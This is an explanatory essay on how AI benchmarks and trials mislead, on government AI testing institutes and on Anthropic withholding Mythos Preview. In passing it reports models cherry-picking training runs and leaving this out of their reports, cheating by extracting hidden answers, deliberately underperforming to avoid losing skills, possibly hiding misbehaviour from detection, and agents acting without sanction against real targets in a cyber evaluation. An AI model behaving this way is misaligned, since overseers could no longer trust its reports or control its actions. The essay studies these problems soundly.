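The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after many hours with the tools. This is a reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's, in which the median employee thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity.

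Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects extremely well, and worked on code so large that the models performed poorly on it. The models were unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

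Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A better objection is that the developers got too little out of the models. They mostly used chat and simple agents, which generate little text per task, and more elaborate methods might have made the models more reliable.

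METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were generally useless. It had recently published research showing that AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person one or two hours. Both findings can be true. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core code for a task, but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would count this as a success, but someone on the project would still have to finish the work.

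Newer models show a similar gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks from their workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% under Epoch AI's standards for its staff. A retest in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard for an employee.

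### METR's follow-up and what has changed since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

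A made-up example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't change the others. AI therefore saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will cover seven hours of work and measure a saving of one hour, or about 14%.

An independent analysis weakly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers withheld were presumably more like the latter.

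METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement and decided to redesign the study. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and returning to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would again be cleaner than real work.

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatically faster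 progress, though the company had said only that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

These findings can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, because they concern a whole company's progress and the projects allowed to use AI weren't chosen at random. Still, the slowdown was measured with tools that are now more than a year and a half old, so it isn't a finding about today's models.

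Measures based on output tend to overstate how much time AI saves. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long engineers would have needed to do their AI-assisted work without AI, and warned that the resulting estimate of time saved was an upper limit. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so AI did not save them all of those hours.

### When models write up their own research

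Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to devise a better way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

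On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Someone who read only the models' own reports would have thought the models had succeeded. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out good results. If a useless method's results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how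 much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check all of the work, which removes part of the benefit of delegating it.

The experiment also produced an example of leaked test data. By the time Owen and Bye finished, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the code it had received for the name "SDPO". Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can invent a training method. It still did not match the original, which suggests that implementing an idea is difficult for these models even when they have already learned it.

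The comparison was demanding because SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer test would compare the models with people who had the same time and budget, including those whose attempts failed.

### How testers miss abilities

Testers can also make a model look less capable than it is, often through the software that connects it to the test. One version of ARC, a family of benchmarks built from unfamiliar puzzles, requires a model to take a series of actions. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when the software instead kept the reasoning and condensed old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

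The higher score is a better guide to what users would get from software that keeps the reasoning. The lower one might still be useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but Costa notes that even then, a fixed computing budget can understate what systems can do or change their ranking. For example, if model A solves 40% of problems on a small budget and 45% on a large one, while model B solves 30% and 60%, a tester who uses only the small budget will conclude that A is better.

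Cheating can make it unclear which way a result is wrong. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

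| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

The last figure clearly overstates what the model can do without cheating. The first may understate it, because a model that cheated at a task might have been able to solve it legitimately. The middle figure has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three robust, and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

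A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then made many more mistakes. The situation was contrived, and nobody knows how often models do this outside experiments.

More capable models might also hide bad behaviour better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds little bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without access to the developer's training records.

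### Fifty attempts at a 5% chance

The number of attempts can matter as much as the software. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and could easily report that the model lacks the ability.

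The 92% figure is the right one to worry about only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker who asks for a program that breaks into a computer can run all 50 versions and keep the one that works. Someone who asks for 50 answers to a medical question and can't tell which are correct has only a 5% chance of picking a right one. Checking can also be slow and expensive. Testing a program that fails takes a few seconds, but a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks and materials.

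The attempts may not be independent either. A 5% average could mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Fifty attempts at one of the rest would then all fail. Testers can tell whether this is happening by reporting how often the model solved each task, as well as the average.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models do well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study of how much models help people with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the ordinary internet. The novices then attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together stood in for a more complex virology procedure.

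Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But the group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

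So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit or a modest harm. It also tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it does not show whether newer models would help novices or whether any model would help a trained biologist.

### Why most forecasts were too low

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

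Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 he estimated that, if trends continued, AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 models had reached 94%.

This does not mean that mathematics tests had understated what models could do in 2025. Test error is the gap between a model's score and its actual ability at the time, while forecast error is the gap between a predicted score and the score a later model got. Even with a perfectly accurate test, every forecaster could be surprised if developers improved their models faster than expected.

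The two errors can be hard to tell apart, since leaked questions would raise a later score and make an earlier forecast look too cautious. But inflated scores can't explain all of Todd's findings, because one concerns revenue, which models can't memorise. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July, though revenue is a poor measure of ability.

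Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Because they had expected extraordinarily fast progress, this is compatible with Todd's conclusion that most people expected too little.

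Changes to the tests make forecasting even harder. Costa compared the scores of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two series could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress. METR's test also supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in Costa's records, so a flaw in its tasks could distort much of the evidence at once, and the many results would wrongly appear to confirm each other independently.

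### How to read a score

Whether tests are more likely to overstate or understate what AI can do depends on what someone wants to know. They are more likely to overstate how useful it is, because benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work and usually come already set up. Overstatement also tends to do more harm. A company that reorganises its work around an inflated score may have to undo the change, while one that underrates a tool can try it again a few months later. A high score is therefore a reason to run a trial, and to measure the results instead of asking staff whether they feel faster.

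Tests are more likely to understate the risk of misuse when attackers can easily check their results, as they often can in computer security. Such attackers can make many attempts and use better tools than the testers had. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its prompts and tools. For laboratory work, written tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice, as the trial with 153 people suggests. But understatement is the more serious error in both fields, because a developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard but can't reverse an attack. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and computer security, and has added safeguards accordingly. As a result of such caution, some legitimate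 biologists and security experts get less help.

Tests of autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without supervision, are not clearly more likely to overstate ability than to understate it. Short, tidy tasks overstate how well a model can manage a long project, while tests understate its ability if it runs with weak software or deliberately underperforms. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A manager who leaves an agent in charge of important work has more to lose if the score is too high, while a developer deciding how closely to guard a model has more to lose if it is too low. If the evidence supports any estimate from 11 to 270 hours, the manager should plan for 11 and the developer for 270.

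## Government institutes built to test AI models

AI companies do much of the testing of their own models before release. Governments wanted their own evidence, so Britain and the United States founded testing institutes in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that now have a similar body. The British and American institutes have carried out dozens of evaluations, but neither can force a company to hand over a model, a power the European Union now has.

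### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech.

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board. People who have worked at AI companies know how to get the best performance from a model, but hiring them means the institute and the companies draw on the same small pool of experts.

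No British law requires companies to let AISI test their models, but companies voluntarily give it access, often before release. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, was its first public analysis of how models' abilities were changing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the government will use the findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers.

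### The American centre and its three names

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long specialised in measurement. In 2024 Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million, far less than AISI now receives.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government (NIST, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the idea a few days earlier, saying of AI that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

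TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". CAISI then took its third name in autumn 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compares American systems with those of adversaries, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last duty gives it a reason to keep quiet about test results that would support regulation.

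Its leadership has been unstable too. The director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). According to the news website The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated the report without confirmation from either department.

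The centre's access to models has grown. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because refusals would hide the dangerous abilities that testers want to measure. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons that they could not share with a company.

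The public sees little of this work. The centre published a 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release but behind the best American models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre needed no permission to test it or write about it. It appears to have published nothing comparable about the unreleased American models.

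### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

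The process starts with a classified test to identify the models that President Trump's executive order covers. The order puts the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of developing the benchmarks (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The developer of a covered model can then give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

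The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme voluntary only "in form", because it creates government benchmarks and a review period where none existed. Companies that hope to sell to federal agencies may find it hard to refuse to take part.

Secret benchmark questions are unlikely to end up in training data, but outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. A mistake could be serious, because a model that wrongly scored too low would not go through the review at all.

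Thirty days is also much too short for some tests. A computer can run thousands of benchmark questions in an afternoon, but a trial like the one with 153 novices in a biology laboratory takes months to recruit for and run. Officials who want to know how much a new model helps a novice will therefore have to guess from older trials or written tests.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them work on safety. Unlike AISI and the American centre, it is part of a regulator.

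Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

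These powers address the problem of access but don't improve the tests. Immature tests may be a bigger problem for the Commission than for AISI. AISI can publish an uncertain result with caveats, but the Commission may have to defend its evidence in court against a company that has lost a market of 450 million people. Companies may also be less frank with an office that can fine them.

### Shared tests and shared software

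In November 2024 the American institute founded an international network of such institutes. By February 2026 the network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). India has a similar institute but is not on that list. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published practices they agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they could not yet answer.

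Members of the network often speak of building a "science of evaluation". In practice much of this is unglamorous work on software and statistics.

AISI's best-known contribution to AI testing is Inspect, free software it released in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of questions or tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Another institute can download the test, run it on the same model and check whether the result is the same. If the results differ, the institute can change one part at a time to find out why. As the last section described, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzles nearly tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning. Two institutes that each wrote their own software could easily disagree by that much without knowing why.

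Countries have also tested systems together. South Korea and Singapore recently checked whether AI agents leak data, and AISI has run joint tests with its American counterpart. When two teams get the same result, it is less likely that one of them set the model up badly. Their agreement does not prove that the test measures the right thing, because both may have used the same flawed questions.

### How much a benchmark score can vary

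A reported score of 80% may refer to a model's accuracy on the test's own questions or to its expected accuracy on similar questions it hasn't been asked. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the statistical guide NIST AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Testers often report one number without specifying which they mean.

The estimates can be the same while the uncertainty is very different. Suppose that a test has *n* questions, and that the model tries each of them *k* times. Let *B* stand for how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and *W* for how much its answers to the same question vary from one try to the next. Then

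uncertainty about these questions = √(*W* / *nk*)

uncertainty about similar questions = √(*B* / *n* + *W* / *nk*)

More tries shrink the part that contains *W*. They don't affect the part that contains only *B*, because asking the same questions again says nothing about questions that are not in the test. With 200 questions, an average score of 80%, and invented values of 0.12 for *B* and 0.04 for *W*, the 95% margins of error would be:

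| Tries per question | These 200 questions | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±4.8 points |

A company could show beyond reasonable doubt that its model beats a rival on a benchmark without showing which model is better at the kind of problem it tests. NIST warns that this may be true of some pairs of models it compared on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

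The guide also recommends a method that statisticians in other fields have used for decades, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1, and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 3. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results. These estimates are often more precise than a plain average, but they rely on more assumptions, which testers have to check.

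NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The difficulty ratings that the question writers assigned, such as "undergraduate" or "expert", were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different things may be hard for models and for people, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty. It is therefore risky to conclude that a model has an expert's abilities because it passed "expert-level" questions.

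An average score can hide differences in consistency. On two other tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid, some of the models scored about 83%. They tended to get the same table problems right or wrong every time, but their answers about a single argument varied more from one try to the next. Repeated attempts would therefore help more with the arguments, which matters if the test is meant to show what a patient attacker could do.

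### Whether scores predict what happens later

Statistical methods can make a model's test score more precise, but to learn whether the score predicts real harm or usefulness, researchers have to compare it with what people later do with the model.

The American centre treats it as an open question how well evaluations before release predict a model's "functionality, risk, and impacts" afterwards, and which kinds of test predict them best. Keller, Steed and Bergman raise both questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They also note that evaluators often neglect to measure outcomes after release, and that many tests lack a human baseline. If an AI system misses 10% of tumours, for example, a hospital can't tell whether to use it without knowing how many its doctors miss.

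Uplift studies are one way to do this, but they are hard to do well. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems and possible solutions. NIST has drafted a guide to evaluating uplift and is taking public comments until February 2027. An earlier draft guide covered ordinary benchmarks. When that draft appeared, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

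### A simulated attack on a company network

In spring 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, which required 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level security challenges.

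The average of 22 steps includes the three complete runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even 7% might be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

AISI cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

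The simulation may also have understated the danger, because models did better when AISI let them process more text. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests could lead governments to underestimate a model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to AISI. The institute now needs harder simulations with working defences, or its tests will soon be saturated, as Anthropic's were with Opus 4.6.

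More realistic tests also bring risks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in a July cyber evaluation, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm, but accepted that its choices in setting up the evaluation had partly enabled the behaviour.

### What the institutes' critics object to

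Few critics think that governments should stop testing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, want governments to do much more of it. They point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommend more money for organisations outside the companies, including AISI and the American centre, to keep writing new ones. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND paper, and the researchers checked it. Osborne and Barez (2026) at Oxford also call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Expert Comment*.

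A common complaint is that companies have too much control over outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely decide what outsiders test, who does it, what they may publish and how people interpret the results. Developers have reportedly also withheld details about their models and set very short deadlines. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, and might benefit if governments made outside evaluation compulsory. They mainly criticise private evaluators, whom companies often pay. A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, but if it relies on voluntary access, a developer can still shorten or refuse the next test.

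Short deadlines can make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular way around them. The chance that it finds nothing is 73% after three days, but only about 4% after 30. If the developer allowed three days and the team found nothing, the developer could truthfully announce that government experts had tested the safeguards and failed to break them.

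*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states another objection in its title. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings. Even an evaluator with full access needs a test that measures the right thing, enough time to run it and the freedom to report a bad result. To learn how Mythos Preview performs against active defenders, AISI needed a different simulation rather than more access.

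Tests can also give people false confidence in a model. Lutnick imagined people coming to the American centre to ask, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" The centre can answer only the first question. It might find that a model failed to help with certain steps towards a weapon, but still not know whether the model gives bad medical advice or behaves differently after an update. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use that evaluators examined. If a company used one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, evaluators who tested only the emails would learn little about whether it treats applicants fairly.

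AISI prints its caveats prominently, and the institutes could argue with some justification that the problem is how people read their results. But companies and ministers tend to leave out the caveats when they mention the tests in advertisements and speeches.

Some American states want firmer outside checks on AI developers. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators, though it does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

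### Have the institutes narrowed the evaluation gap?

The institutes have probably narrowed the gap in computer security. A simulated network with 32 steps is much closer to a real attack than a multiple-choice test is, and AISI can say fairly precisely how the simulation differs from a real attack. The institutes have also helped companies repair their products. In 2025, for example, OpenAI credited the American centre with finding two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. This work is useful even without knowing how well tests predict real-world harm, because a flaw is worth fixing whether or not anyone would have exploited it.

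The institutes' work on whether test results predict what happens after release has mostly consisted of defining the question more exactly and proposing ways to study it. Keller and colleagues still list it as an open question. The institutes are well placed to make progress on it. Before each release, they could write down what they expect their results to mean in practice, such as which kinds of attack will become more common, and check a year later. The American centre has done more than 40 evaluations and could have built a useful record by now, but it has not published one.

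There is also no well-known case of an institute's result delaying a release. The closest is Mythos Preview, but Anthropic itself discovered that the model could find severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system, and then restricted it. An institute may have privately persuaded a company to wait, and either side might have preferred not to announce it.

The review period in the June order could make such delays more likely, because a company that shares its model 30 days early has time to change its plans. But if officials found something alarming just before the period ended, American law would still let the company decide what to do. In the EU, the Commission could restrict the model if its evidence was strong enough to withstand a challenge.

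## Whether admitting ignorance is marketing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at breaking into computers, and several security experts called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI faced the same accusation in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, a far weaker model. Critics are also suspicious when companies admit that they don't understand their models, since this can make the models sound powerful. Both decisions are now old enough to compare the companies' claims with what happened.

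### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

GPT-2 was an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version.

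In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that it usually took a few tries to get good text, that staff had picked the published samples by hand, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also said it was "not sure" that withholding the model was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce it. But the announcement ended with a job advertisement. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

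Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Others pointed out that people had been faking pictures with Photoshop for years. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

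OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next, in May, was about a quarter. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that after six months OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions. OpenAI's research partners had found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles, and five other groups had already reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, and no disaster followed.

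In hindsight OpenAI was roughly right about GPT-2's abilities but too worried about misuse. No misuse was recorded in the first six months, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI worried too much, because it had not yet released the version it feared most. The five copies suggest that withholding the model could only have delayed others' access to a similar one by a few months.

### What Anthropic claimed and withheld in 2026

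Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview seven years after that announcement, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the decision was more marketing, according to InfoQ (2026).

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Together they got up to $100 million of free use, after which they would have to pay.

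Finding a vulnerability is a different skill from writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could do both and combine the results into a complete attack. In one experiment in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

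Anthropic kept most of the details secret because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of some of the secret documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one letter changes the code, and nobody can work out the document from the code alone. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April, but not that the vulnerability was serious.

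The security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), flyingpenguin complains that outsiders could not reproduce the main results, and notes that Anthropic had filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. But some independent observers approved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", and a Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), called the process public-spirited.

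### How the Mythos claims held up

The claim about exploits held up well. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13). Some sceptics had judged it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 based on results from an early version or on nearly saturated tests. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that a newer version could complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

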